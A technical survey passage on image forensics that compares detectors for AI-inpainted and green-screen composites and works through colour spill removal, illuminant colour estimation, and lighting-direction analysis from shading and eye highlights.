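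These results show that the successful localisers were using fragile statistics. The edits may still have had halos, since CAT-Net could miss a halo that a person would notice. The low scores of MVSS-Net++ would be evidence against halos if it detected them reliably, but it may have failed because its training pictures looked different from the test pictures.

Several results from 2026 support that second explanation. Some of them use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the localiser's mask and the true mask, divided by the total area the two masks cover. For a single picture, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

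*Impostor* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 100,000 edits from seven recent editing models, with up to nine altered regions in a picture. An automated agent planned each edit and rejected poor results. Two people then checked every remaining picture and kept it only if both thought it looked like a natural photo and the mask matched the edit, which removed about 16% of the candidates. An MVSS-Net trained on older manual forgeries had an IoU of only 0.07 on the finished set. But it also scored only 0.23 on IMD2020, a collection of manual forgeries it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.67 on its own training collection. Since the network also does badly on unfamiliar manual forgeries, its low score on *Impostor* is weak evidence about whether generated patches have halos.

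Retraining on Impostor helped a great deal. On Impostor's test pictures, MVSS-Net then reached an F1 of 0.59, CAT-Net 0.68, and PANet, the new detector that Li and colleagues propose, 0.85. PANet compares what a region depicts with its fine texture. Saving the pictures as JPEGs at quality 85 reduced PANet's average IoU over five datasets from 0.60 to 0.38, so it too depends heavily on detail that compression removes. But Impostor's results don't separate pasted-back edits from regenerated ones, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from finding a join.

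*Bridging the Micro-Macro Gap* (Liang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares localisers on OpenSDI, a collection that Mareen and colleagues list as containing only pasted-back local edits. All the localisers were trained on edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5. MVSS-Net scored an F1 of 0.64 on new edits by that model, but only 0.09 on edits by FLUX.1. For comparison, a version not trained for the task scored 0.08 on TGIF2. If the trained version had learned to find a halo caused by pasting, it should have done better on FLUX.1, because pasting uses the same arithmetic whichever model generated the patch. It had probably learned something about Stable Diffusion's texture instead.

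CAT-Net did much the same in that comparison, scoring 0.75 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.08 on FLUX.1. Yet the original CAT-Net, which was not trained on generated patches, scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the FLUX.1 edits in TGIF2. The two tests used different pictures, and the OpenSDI files may not have kept a useful compression history. Retraining may also have made CAT-Net rely on Stable Diffusion's texture instead of compression traces. A localiser's name alone doesn't show which evidence it uses, because that also depends on its training pictures and the files it receives.

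The evidence for a statistical seam therefore comes mainly from the original CAT-Net, which works when the area around the edit is untouched and fails after regeneration or recompression. The compositing equation explains why visible halos are probably rare in competent pasted-back edits, but they were not counted in any of these experiments.

### Looking for the edge itself

*EDGER* tests more directly how much edges help. Its edge detector subtracts a blurred copy of the picture from the original, leaving the fine texture, and applies filters that respond to abrupt changes. The researchers trained it to draw a soft band along the mask line in pasted-back edits from the 2024 TGIF collection. They then gave the picture and the resulting edge map to SegFormer, a general-purpose network for dividing pictures into regions.

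The test set contained 3,043 pasted-back edits made with other inpainting tools. Some images had more than 100 million pixels, while the training images were at most about 1,000 pixels on a side. Shrinking the large images to fit the network destroyed fine detail, so the researchers cut them into tiles and reassembled the results.

| Method | IoU |
|---|---|
| SegFormer on the shrunken picture | 0.305 |
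| CAT-Net, tiled | 0.351 |
| MVSS-Net, tiled | 0.355 |
| SegFormer, tiled | 0.370 |
| SegFormer with the edge map, tiled | 0.442 |
| Region classifier alone | 0.384 |
| Edge and region results combined | 0.590 |

MVSS-Net and CAT-Net perform almost equally well here after training on the same pictures. This is further evidence that training data caused much of the large gap between them in TGIF2. Compression history may also have contributed to that gap, because entrants in the competition that supplied the pictures are asked to handle resized and recompressed files, where CAT-Net would have lost its main advantage.

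The edge map contains useful information. When the researchers gave a simpler network only the edge map, it scored 0.366, about as good as SegFormer with only the picture. A boundary is therefore detectable in at least some pasted-back edits, even from unfamiliar tools. But the researchers discarded box-shaped training masks, so all the masks they used followed the outlines of objects. The detector could have learned to favour the outlines of likely objects over signs of pasting, and separating the two would require a test on random rectangles.

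Even with better training, a detector can't use edges to tell a tile wholly inside a large generated region from a tile of untouched photo, because neither contains a boundary. Where there is a boundary, its position doesn't show which side is generated. EDGER therefore has a separate branch for judging regions. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish regenerated pictures from all others, then moved it across each test picture in overlapping windows of 336 by 336 pixels to build a map of suspicious areas.

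This map was too coarse to capture thin structures, and it missed many edited pixels in small pictures. The edge branch was better at both but left errors in large pictures made of many tiles. The final mask uses the higher of the two scores at each pixel. Its IoU of 0.590 is well above either branch's, so the branches must often be right about different pixels. An analyst checking a pasted-back edit should examine both the inside and the outline of a suspicious region.

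### One decoder on both sides of the line

In a regenerated edit, the decoder redraws the whole frame, so neither side of the mask line keeps the camera's original noise or the source file's compression history intact. This explains why CAT-Net's score falls almost to zero. TruFor averages 0.14, but it scores 0.22 on object masks and only 0.08 on random ones, so much of its success may come from guessing that an object was edited.

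There may still be a faint seam if the software joined old and new content before decoding. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, analyse a common form of inpainting that does this at every denoising step:

z = m × z_new + (1 − m) × z_photo

Here z_new is the model's latest version of the latent code, z_photo is the original photo's code with a matching amount of noise, and m is the mask. This is the compositing equation applied to compressed cells instead of pixels.

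Their theory uses what they call local energy, the average squared difference between a pixel and its neighbours. It predicts low energy inside the generated region, because diffusion models and decoders tend to smooth away the irregular noise of a camera sensor. It also predicts a spike along the mask line, where neighbouring cells come from two sources that don't quite match. They measure local energy by comparing each pixel with the eight around it, and they limit the effect of large differences so that strong outlines in the scene don't hide the faint noise.

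The prediction about the interior assumes that the authentic part of the picture still has its sensor noise, but in regenerated edits the decoder has redrawn that part too. If the decoder smooths away fine noise, as Wang and colleagues argue, it should do so both inside and outside the edited area. Their argument is therefore stronger for pasted-back edits, whose surroundings keep the camera's noise. Plain skies and walls have low energy in genuine photos as well, so Wang and colleagues' detector needs a second network to recognise objects and discard such areas.

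The predicted spike doesn't depend on sensor noise, so it could survive regeneration. The low scores in TGIF2 don't refute the prediction, because none of the localisers tested there was built to look for the spike. But the spike would appear only if the software joined two latent codes along a mask. An editor that follows a text instruction and regenerates the whole image has no mask to join them along, so it wouldn't produce the spike.

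### Training on regenerated edits

Mareen and colleagues also fine-tuned two localisers, TruFor and MMFusion, on regenerated edits from Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, with both object and random masks. TruFor's average F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.78 on random masks, and from 0.22 to about 0.72 on object masks. Regeneration therefore leaves some difference between the edited region and the rest that a network can learn to detect, even when the region is an arbitrary rectangle.

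The evidence MMFusion learned to detect was specific to the generator. When it trained only on FLUX.1 edits with object masks, it scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on object-masked edits by the three FLUX.1 models. It scored 0.20 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 2. In the combined experiment, the training pictures included edits by every test generator. Its high scores are therefore a best case, since an investigator rarely knows which model made an edit.

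Models trained only on object masks generally did worse on random ones, with Stable Diffusion XL as the exception. In one example, a version of TruFor trained this way correctly marked a generated tennis racket, although its training set contained no rackets. In another edit of the same photo, the generator had changed a rectangle in the background, visibly altering a sign, but TruFor marked the untouched racket instead. It had learned, at least in part, to find the most prominent object. Adding random masks to the training set reduced this bias without lowering the scores on object masks.

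It is still unclear what the retrained networks detect. They detected FLUX.1 edits more easily than Stable Diffusion 2 edits. TruFor scored 0.76 to 0.87 on FLUX.1 edits and 0.49 on Stable Diffusion 2 edits when the masks were objects. This may be because FLUX.1 reproduces the unedited area more faithfully, which could leave a stronger contrast with the invented content. But Stable Diffusion XL reproduces that area least faithfully, and TruFor still scored 0.68 on its edits. Mareen and colleagues found only weak correlations between their quality measures and F1, and suggest measuring the contrast between the edited and unedited areas directly.

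Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, think the usual training labels are part of the problem. A localiser is normally trained to label pixels inside the mask as fake and pixels outside it as real. In a regenerated edit, the outside pixels have also passed through the autoencoder, so these labels teach the network to ignore traces of generation and rely on object shapes or the mask's border. For example, they show an entirely generated picture in which a conventionally trained localiser marked only one object-shaped area.

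Their explanation fits regenerated edits well, but it can't fully explain why detectors do poorly on unfamiliar generators. OpenSDI's edits are pasted back into the original image, so "real" is the correct label for nearly everything outside the mask. Yet in their own OpenSDI comparison, TruFor's F1 still fell from 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator it was trained on, to about 0.10 on FLUX.1.

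AI enhancement after the edit, such as generative upscaling, generally weakens the traces that localisers use.

### Edits made without a mask

An editor that follows a text instruction may leave no mask line, but a localiser might still recognise the changed object. *LocateEdit-Bench* contains 231,000 such edits by four open models: Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. Each edit adds an object, replaces one or changes one of its attributes. Since the editors supply no masks, the researchers used a language model to name the altered object and a segmentation model, SAM 3, to outline it.

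Every localiser tested did fairly well after training on edits by all four models. SegFormer had the highest F1, at 0.87, followed by Mesorch, a forensic network built on SegFormer, at 0.86. PSCC-Net, which concentrates on low-level anomalies, came last at 0.76. The paper concludes that a localiser must use the content of a picture as well as its fine detail.

However, object recognition may account for much of the scores. Every mask outlines an object, so a network that is good at outlining objects can score well by choosing the most likely one, much as TruFor did with the tennis racket. SegFormer's resistance to compression also suggests object recognition. Its F1 fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 when the researchers saved the pictures at JPEG quality 75, a harsher setting than the one that ruined CAT-Net's results on pasted-back edits. All the localisers still did much worse on editors they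 hadn't trained on, especially BAGEL, so they must have learned something about each editor's output too.

The paper also reports that regions edited by Qwen-Image-Edit are darker and less colourful than their backgrounds. That is weak evidence of a trace, because objects often differ from their backgrounds in ordinary photos. Comparing the edited regions with the same regions before editing would show whether the editor caused the difference.

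In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much localisers depend on an edit looking strange. For each photo, they used an editor to replace the same object twice, once with something plausible and once with something wrong. For example, a book might rest on a shelf in one version and pass through the shelf in the other. They estimated a mask for each result and kept the pair only if the two masks had an IoU of at least 0.5. Using 6,500 photos and four editors, they produced 47,747 sets, each containing an original photo and two edits.

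Nine public localisers were tested on three groups of photos without retraining. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the average IoU was lower for plausible edits than for strange ones. Scores were low for both kinds of edit. On the COCO photos, CAT-Net scored about 0.05 for each kind, while TruFor scored 0.07 for plausible edits and 0.09 for strange ones. ObjectFormer, the best localiser on those photos, scored 0.19 and 0.22 respectively.

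The gap persisted when Zhuang and colleagues accounted for the size of the edited region and how much its pixels changed. Part of these localisers' limited success therefore came from detecting objects that looked out of place. An ordinary-looking change, such as replacing one book with another, gives them fewer cues, and a careful forger would also prefer this kind of edit.

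## Colour spill and mismatched light colour

Errors in a matte damage a narrow strip along the actor's outline. Spill can reach further in, onto solid skin and cloth. The camera records this green light as part of the actor's own colour, so even a perfect matte doesn't remove it.

### How a screen tints the subject

The screen's matt surface scatters green light in every direction, including forwards onto the actor. In each colour channel, the camera receives

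C = ρ(L + S)

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, L is the light from the lamps and S is the light from the screen. S is large in the green channel and small in the other two. A white shirt reflects most of it and turns visibly green, while a black coat hardly changes.

The tint also depends on which way a surface faces. When an actor looks at the camera, the screen is behind them, so little green light reaches the middle of the face. Much more reaches the ears, the sides of the neck and the backs of the shoulders, which form the outline in the picture. Loose hair catches light from behind and lets some of it through. Shiny surfaces can mirror the screen, and the online matting guide *Green Spill* lists glasses, jewellery and wet skin as examples.

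Spill also causes keying errors. A green reflection on a chrome cup looks like background, so the software may cut a hole in the cup. *Fast Training Data Acquisition for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) reports that colour bleeding and reflection strongly reduce the quality of the cut-out for metallic, transparent and bright objects. According to *Green Spill*, the tint on ordinary skin can lead software to set α too low, which makes a solid shoulder partly transparent.

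People rarely notice the tint on set, because a greenish edge has little contrast against a green screen and the screen explains the colour. The edge stands out much more over a grey street, where nothing in view could have cast green light. FXhome's *Spill suppression*, a manual page for the keying program PhotoKey, shows a woman whose hair looks normal in front of the screen but has an obvious green edge once the program removes the screen.

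### What removal leaves behind

A common way to remove spill is to limit each pixel's green value to the larger of its red and blue values:

G′ = min(G, max(R, B))

A pixel of (150, 190, 110) becomes (150, 150, 110). For a blue screen, the software limits blue instead.

*Green Spill* describes a variant that limits green to the average of red and blue, then adds half the excess to each of them. For the same pixel, the average is 130 and the excess is 60, so red and blue gain 30 each and the result is (180, 130, 140). The guide claims that this preserves the pixel's brightness, but it preserves only the sum of the three values, 450. Green contributes most to perceived brightness, so with the standard video weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue), brightness falls from about 169 to 146.

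This table applies both rules to four invented surfaces. The scarf has no spill on it.

| Surface | Real colour | Recorded colour | Green limited to the larger of red and blue | Excess over the average shared out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White shirt | (190, 190, 190) | (200, 240, 200) | (200, 200, 200) | (220, 200, 220) |
| Skin | (140, 110, 90) | (150, 190, 110) | (150, 150, 110) | (180, 130, 140) |
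| Brown hair at the outline | (80, 60, 50) | (90, 150, 80) | (90, 90, 80) | (122.5, 85, 112.5) |
| Green scarf | (60, 140, 70) | (60, 140, 70) | (60, 70, 70) | (97.5, 65, 107.5) |

The simple limit works well on the shirt, because a neutral surface should have equal amounts of all three colours. Skin should have much less green than red, but the limit only lowers green to the level of red, so the skin stays yellowish. The brown hair turns almost grey. The scarf loses its colour altogether, because the limit removes the green of the cloth along with the green light. The averaging rule makes the skin pink and the scarf purple.

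Artists can protect green clothing with a mask or weaken the correction. *Green Spill* recommends accepting some tint in difficult shots because overcorrection can look worse, so some spill in finished work is deliberate.

Neither rule adds the light that the actor would have received in the new place. Someone standing in front of a sunset should have orange light on their hair, but the corrected hair is grey. PhotoKey has a mode that replaces the green with simulated spill, using colours from a blurred copy of the new background. The colours are plausible, but the mode can't add light from beside or behind the camera because the background picture doesn't show those areas.

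### Forensic tests for spill

Researchers have done very little forensic work on spill itself. In their 2016 paper on blur in green-screen video, Bagiwa and colleagues called the detection of chroma-key compositing understudied. In *Autoencoder with recurrent neural networks for video forgery detection* (2017), D'Avino, Cozzolino and colleagues found only a few papers on it. Their methods relied on unusual correlations in the green channel around edges, compression statistics, and, in Bagiwa's case, blur. None measured how green the subject was. D'Avino and colleagues tried to reproduce the green-channel method but could not get acceptable results.

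Their own detector would miss a smooth tint. It learns the fine texture of 50 frames known to be genuine, then flags areas whose texture doesn't match. It isolates that texture with a filter that outputs zero wherever brightness changes gradually, which also removes most of a soft green cast.

In *Frames Preprocessing Methods for Chromakey Classification in Video*, Bessonnitsyn, Chebykin and colleagues (2024) trained two newer detectors on 156 YouTube videos and tested them on 44 others. One follows moving outlines and the other compares noise levels. The better one had an F1 of 0.67 on single frames and 0.76 on whole videos, although the researchers tuned one of the cut-offs on the test videos, which may inflate the second figure. Both detectors analyse the video in greyscale, so spill cannot contribute to either score. The paper also reports that the detectors work poorly on films, where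 careful finishing hides the artefacts.

A direct test for spill would be easy to write. It could compare how far green exceeds red and blue along a person's outline with the same measurement for the area inside it and for other objects in the scene. Grass, painted walls and some fluorescent lamps would cause false alarms. The rule for removing spill might leave a better trace than the tint itself, because every pixel it corrects ends up with green exactly equal to red or blue. Such pixels are rare in real skin, so a large group of them on a face would be suspicious. But colour grading and JPEG compression would blur the pattern, and nobody appears to have tested it.

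### Estimating the colour of a lamp

Forensic researchers have worked much more on the related problem of whether the same light fell on everything in the picture. If an actor lit by a bluish flash is added to a shot of people lit by warm bulbs, the light on their faces should differ in colour even after a perfect key.

The difficulty is separating the colour of the light from the colour of the surface. Riess and Angelopoulou (2010), in *Scene Illumination as an Indicator of Image Manipulation*, use highlights to do this. The brighter the highlight, the closer the pixel comes to the colour of the lamp. For the red channel, their method uses the relation

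R / (R + G + B) = p × 1 / (R + G + B) + Γ

where Γ is the share of red in the lamp's light and p depends on the surface and the geometry. This is a straight line. If the analyst plots red's share of each pixel against the inverse of the pixel's total brightness, the line meets the vertical axis at Γ.

Suppose a matt part of a surface has RGB values of (100, 60, 40) and a shinier part has (180, 130, 90). Red's share is 0.50 at a total of 200 and 0.45 at a total of 400. If we plot red's share against inverse brightness and extend the line to zero, where the highlight would be infinitely bright, we get 0.40, so 40% of the lamp's light is red. The same calculation gives 35% for green and 25% for blue.

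Real pixels are noisy, so the program divides the picture into regions of similar colour and each region into small patches. It rejects patches whose pixels don't form a sloping line, then combines the estimates from the remaining patches by voting to find the colour of the light. It fills each region with its estimated light colour to produce an illuminant map. The analyst can also choose two reference regions, such as two faces, and get a greyscale map showing which of the two lights every other region resembles more.

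On two standard collections of photos with a single known light, the method's median error was 4.4 degrees, measured as the angle between the true and estimated colours. An error of that size would make a white lamp seem to have about 12% more red and 7% less blue than it does. A simpler method, which assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey, had median errors of 8.8 and 7.0 degrees on the same collections.

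Forgery detection needs separate estimates of light colour for small regions, often in scenes with several lamps, and no collection of such images with known answers existed. Riess and Angelopoulou looked at about 430 photos with mixed or unusual lighting but only 10 forgeries, and they gave no detection rate. Mixed lighting can make an unedited photo look like a splice. In one of their examples, a flash lit the people in front and warmer light reached those behind, so the map of estimated light colour changed gradually from blue to red. The analyst has to decide whether each change fits the positions of the people and lamps. In one forgery, the inserted woman's colour looked plausible at first, and she stood out only because she was facing away from the restaurant lights that seemed to be illuminating her.

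Shadows also pull the estimate towards the object's colour, and the method fails on some materials. A fluorescent suit produced extreme values, and metals don't follow the reflection model. Riess and Angelopoulou recommend comparing similar materials, such as the faces in a crowd.

### Comparing faces automatically

De Carvalho, Riess and colleagues (2013) built a detector based on that advice in *Exposing Digital Image Forgeries by Illumination Color Classification*. The user draws a box around each face. The program makes two illuminant maps, one from highlights and one from a refined version of the grey-average assumption, and describes the texture and edges of the maps inside each box. A trained classifier then checks every pair of faces for consistency, and the program labels the picture a forgery if any pair fails.

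The researchers built DSO-1, a collection of 100 original group photos and 100 forgeries in which they had added at least one person, adjusting colour and brightness where necessary. The detector's AUC was 86.3% on DSO-1, and 82.6% when they trained it on DSO-1 and tested it on DSI-1, a set of 50 pictures from the internet. Two older colour methods classified only 53% to 57% of the DSO-1 pictures correctly, where guessing gives 50%. People recruited online recognised 90.9% of the originals but only 38.3% of the forgeries, while the detector caught 67% of the forgeries.

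Resaving the pictures undid much of this. Accuracy was 69% after JPEG compression at quality 90, 64% at quality 80 and 63.5% at quality 70. It fell to 59% when the researchers added noise and 61.5% when they changed brightness or contrast. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AUC of 86.3%. However, in *Illumination Inconsistency Sleuthing for Exposing Composition Telltales in Digital Images*, Carvalho, Pedrini and Rocha report 94% accuracy for a later method, which they describe as 15 percentage points better. That implies about 79% for the 2013 detector on undamaged files.

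The loss at quality 90 is surprising for a test of light colour, since such mild compression barely changes the average colour of a face. De Carvalho and colleagues attribute it to block patterns that disturb the division into regions. The classifier may also have partly learned differences in noise or sharpness between the inserted person and the rest of the image, because its inputs describe the fine structure of the maps as well as their colours. A good score on DSO-1 therefore does not prove that the detector recognised two different light sources.

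*Illuminant-Based Transformed Spaces for Image Forensics* describes the later method in full. The method analyses the maps in several colour spaces and also indicates which face is probably false. It reached 94% on DSO-1 but only 84% on DSI-1.

Mixed lighting remains a problem for the automatic version. If a flash lights one person and a street lamp lights another, the colour of the light on their faces will differ even in a genuine photo, so de Carvalho and colleagues leave the user to choose faces that should share a light. Because a single inconsistent pair of faces is enough to flag the whole picture, false alarms are more likely in large groups. Four faces make six pairs, so if each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the pairs were independent, a genuine photo of four people would have about a 26% chance of being flagged.

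### Green tints in generated edits

A model doesn't use a green screen when it adds a person to a photo, so the edit normally has no colour spill. An analyst can't conclude anything from the absence of spill, because ordinary photos and well-finished green-screen shots have none either.

A green rim with no visible cause is more useful, because it suggests that someone keyed part of the picture. It doesn't show that the result is deceptive or that no AI was involved. A user may have given an AI model a photo that already contained spill, or the model could have learned to imitate green rims from badly keyed pictures in its training data. Nobody seems to have measured how often models imitate spill this way.

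Some generative tools also use a key colour. In *Beyond Code and Pixels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a slide-making system that has an image model draw several objects on a plain coloured field, then cuts them out. They report that the model's output can contain spill and uneven field colour. The system estimates the actual field colour from the border of the picture and removes leftover tint only from partly transparent pixels, so a tint on the solid part of an object would remain. The same steps could produce an object for pasting into a photo. Spill on that object would still be a sign of keying, but the keyed source would be a generated picture and not a film set.

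### Colour shifts from the model

A generated patch can also have the wrong colour because the model changes colours slightly while encoding and decoding the photo. Stable Diffusion XL is an extreme case. Mareen and colleagues left its pasted-back edits out of TGIF2 because the model discolours the whole image, and the difference is "extremely visible" when the patch goes back into the original photo.

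In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found milder colour shifts in other models and identified two causes. The autoencoder doesn't reproduce broad areas of colour exactly, and the error grows each time a picture passes through it. The latent codes the model generates also differ slightly from those of real photos, so the decoder can give them different colours even if it reproduces real photos well. By contrast, when two photographed layers don't match, it is usually because different cameras recorded them under different lights.

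The shift is much easier to see in a pasted-back edit than in a regenerated one. If the model makes a grey wall 12 levels too red, a regenerated edit shifts the entire wall, and the picture looks as if it has a mild filter. In a pasted-back edit, only the patch is shifted, so the colour jumps by 12 levels at the mask line. Blurring the mask turns the jump into a ramp, but the middle of the patch is still too red.

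Wang and colleagues measure the mismatch by smoothing the edited picture and comparing how its colours change near the mask line with how they change there in the original. An investigator without the original or the mask can't make this comparison, but can look for a slight change of colour across a surface that should be uniform.

Regenerated edits can also have such seams. *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) shows that joining old and new content in latent form can produce colour jumps, because the autoencoder was trained on complete images and not on two joined codes. Both papers describe retraining the decoder to hide the problem. A visible seam is therefore evidence of an edit, but improved tools may not leave one.

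A colour shift could also affect the face test. If someone pastes a generated face into a photo and the patch is slightly too red, the program's result might wrongly indicate a different lamp. Regenerating the whole picture would shift every face in a similar way, leaving smaller colour differences between them to detect. De Carvalho and colleagues tested only composites of photographed people, so their results don't show how well the method works on either kind of edit.

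### Light that should bounce

Every coloured object reflects some of its colour onto nearby objects, as a green screen does onto an actor, but more weakly. A red sofa makes the white wall behind it slightly pink, and a blue wall would tint the sofa. If someone adds the sofa afterwards, both kinds of tint have to appear in the right places for the edit to look right.

When only the masked area is pasted back into the original photo, a new red sofa cannot tint the wall outside the mask. Any pink the model painted on the wall inside the mask stops at the mask's edge. Removing a red sofa can leave its pink glow on the wall outside the mask. A film composite also lacks the light a new object would reflect onto its surroundings, unless the artist adds it by hand. A model that regenerates the whole image can recolour the wall, but may not do so correctly.

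The effect is usually small. Suppose the sofa takes up a tenth of the view from a point on the wall, receives the same white light as the wall, and reflects 60% of the red and 10% of the green and blue. It then adds 6% to the red light on the wall and 1% to the other two colours. A wall of (200, 200, 200) becomes (212, 202, 202), before the camera adjusts the tones. This shifts the colour by about 1.3 degrees, less than a third of the median error of Riess and Angelopoulou's method. Comparing the wall near the sofa with the same wall further away would be more sensitive, because errors caused by the paint would mostly cancel out.

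Wrong bounce light could expose a composite, a pasted-back edit or a regenerated edit, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often it does. The closest studies rate the quality of edits. *PICABench* (2025) lists mismatched colour temperature among the common faults when an editor adds a lamp to a photo, and *PhysInsert* (2026) includes test cases in which a new object should visibly change its surroundings. Neither tests whether an analyst could use such faults to tell edited pictures from real ones.

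The most careful measurements come from Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*. They photographed indoor scenes with a lamp off and on, collecting 1,000 pairs of photos, and used six image-editing models to switch the lamp on or off in one photo from each pair. They then compared the change in light at each pixel with the real change. The best models, led by Google's Nano Banana Pro, came remarkably close to the real change, but all six made more errors in areas that received little light from the lamp.

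Bounced light may matter most in those dim areas, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. The labelled regions cover shadows, highlights and difficult materials such as metal and glass, but not coloured light from neighbouring objects. The scoring is also designed to ignore the overall colour of the lamp and any change in the picture's white balance, so an editor could light the room in the wrong colour and still score well. Because the lamp was already in the photo, the study didn't test whether editors can correctly tint the surroundings of a new object.

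A test of bounce light as evidence of editing would also need many genuine photos, because they too can contain coloured light with no visible source. For example, a red curtain just outside the frame can turn a white wall pink.

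## Shading and the direction of light

Matching the colours of two layers doesn't change their shading, so an actor lit from the left on set stays brighter on that side in front of any new background. An analyst can measure this shading without finding a seam, using broad changes in brightness that mostly survive resizing and compression. The method could therefore work on regenerated edits as well as pasted-back ones, if generative models get the direction of light wrong by enough to measure.

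Johnson and Farid (2005) showed in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies in lighting* how to estimate the direction of a light source from a single photo. They had in mind composites such as two people standing side by side, where the forger has to match the lighting of two photographs.

### From brightness to direction

A matte surface is brightest where it faces the lamp and gets darker as it turns away. For one distant lamp, the brightness of a point is

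I = L·N + A

N is the surface normal, an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the surface. L is an arrow that points towards the lamp and whose length is the lamp's strength. A is the ambient light, which reaches every side equally. The product L·N is the length of L multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A lamp of strength 100 therefore adds 100 to a point that faces it, 71 to a point turned 45° away and nothing to a point turned 90° away.

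The analyst can measure the brightness I from the pixels and wants to find the light direction L, but the photo doesn't record the surface normal N, the direction each surface faces. Johnson and Farid solved this by using the object's outline. At the outline of a rounded object, the surface is just turning out of view, so its normal lies flat in the picture, at right angles to the outline, and the analyst can measure its angle directly.

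Suppose an analyst reads the brightness at three points on the outlines of two people in the same photo, measuring angles anticlockwise from the right.

| Direction the surface faces | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 136.6 | 75.9 |
| 45° | 146.6 | 136.6 |
| 90° (up) | 100 | 146.6 |

For the first person, the three points give three equations:

Lx + A = 136.6

0.707Lx + 0.707Ly + A = 146.6

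Ly + A = 100

The first and last equations give Lx = 136.6 − A and Ly = 100 − A. Substituting these into the middle equation gives A = 50, so L = (86.6, 50). This arrow has a length of 100 and points 30° above the horizontal. The same steps for the second person give the same strength and ambient light, but a light direction of 75°. The light direction shouldn't differ by 45° between two people standing in the same sunlight, so one of them may have come from another photo.

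Real outlines supply many more points, and noise prevents any single L and A from fitting them all. The software chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and recorded brightness. If each row of a matrix M contains cos θ, sin θ and 1 for a point facing direction θ, and b lists the recorded values, the solution is

(Lx, Ly, A) = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb

The points must face a wide range of directions. In the example above, an error of three brightness levels in the middle reading (143.6 instead of 146.6) shifts the first lamp's estimated direction only from 30° to about 28°. If the three points had faced 20°, 35° and 50°, the same error would have shifted the estimate from 30° to −2°. Brightness hardly changes over such a short arc, so a little noise looks like a different lamp. *Illumination Analysis in Physics-based Image Forensics* (Riess, 2017) recommends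 a range of about 120° or more for a stable result, but Riess and his colleagues regularly could not find that much outline in a single material.

### Several lights

The equation for one lamp fails when lamps light different sides of an object. Suppose two equal lamps of strength 100 stand to the left and right of an object, with ambient light of 50. The object's left and right sides have a brightness of 150, while its top and bottom have 50. The arrows to the two lamps cancel out, so the equation's best fit to these values is L = 0 and A = 100, which predicts the same brightness all the way round.

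Johnson and Farid (2007) therefore replaced the single lamp with a model of more complex lighting that still needs only a few numbers. It uses spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth patterns on a sphere that can be added together in different amounts, much as a sound can be built from pure tones. Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, gives the three-dimensional version:

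I = πl₀Y₀ + (2π/3)(l₁Y₁ + l₂Y₂ + l₃Y₃) + (π/4)(l₄Y₄ + … + l₈Y₈)

Each Y is one of the patterns, evaluated at the surface normal N = (x, y, z), where z points along the camera's line of sight. The nine unknown coefficients, l₀ to l₈, describe the lighting. Apart from constant factors, these are the patterns:

| Order | Patterns | Lighting they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | 1 | Ambient light |
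| First | x, y, z | Light from the side, from above or below, and from the front or back |
| Second | xy, yz, xz, 3z² − 1, x² − y² | More complex combinations, such as light from two opposite sides |

For the two lamps, 100 + 50(x² − y²) gives the correct brightness at the left, right, top and bottom.

Nine numbers are enough to describe the shading of a matte surface because each point collects light from half of all possible directions, which blurs out fine detail in the lighting. According to Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, patterns up to the second order capture over 99% of the energy in this shading, while ambient light and one dominant direction capture about 87%.

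The equation is still linear in the unknowns, so least squares works as before, with at least nine points. On an outline, z is zero, so the model has only five coefficients. Recovering all nine requires normals from across the surface. Riess describes how Kee and Farid obtained these normals by fitting a three-dimensional face model to each face. The fitted model makes thousands of pixels available and lets the analyst estimate how far the light comes from the front, but the method works only for faces.

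### Highlights in the eyes

Eyes are shiny, so a lamp often leaves a small bright spot on them. In *Exposing digital forgeries through specular highlights on the eye*, Johnson and Farid (2007) use that spot to estimate the direction of the lamp, then compare the estimates for different people in the same photo.

A shiny surface reflects light at the same angle at which it arrives, so the surface normal at a highlight points halfway between the camera and the lamp. If the normal is 20° to the right of the line to the camera, the lamp is 40° to the right. Any error in the normal therefore doubles in the estimated direction of the lamp. The front of the eye curves with a radius of about 8 mm, and the iris is about 12 mm across. In a photo where the iris spans 20 pixels, misplacing the highlight by one pixel changes the estimated direction by about 9°. The method therefore needs a fairly close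 portrait, and heavy compression may leave too few usable pixels.

### Where the shading model fails

The equation assumes a distant light, such as the sun. A table lamp may be too close. If two friends sit a metre apart, with a lamp at head height two metres in front of the point midway between them, its light reaches them from directions 28° apart. The outline test exaggerates this difference because it measures only the direction within the picture. It would show light coming from the right on one friend and from the left on the other, a difference of 180°, even though the photo is genuine.

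The object must also be convex, bulging outwards everywhere, so that no part of it shades another or reflects light onto it. People in clothes are not convex. *Gradient-Based Illumination Description for Image Forgery Detection* (Matern, Riess and Stamminger, 2019) notes that an analyst tracing an outline has to avoid creases and the shadow of the head on the body. Small changes in the tracing can change the lighting estimate considerably.

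The surface must be matte. Riess shows a synthetic ski suit that reflects light quite differently, and he also advises leaving out hair. Patterns on a surface can also imitate shading. Jeans that fade gradually from dark to pale look much like a leg that curves towards the light, and make-up can have the same effect on a face.

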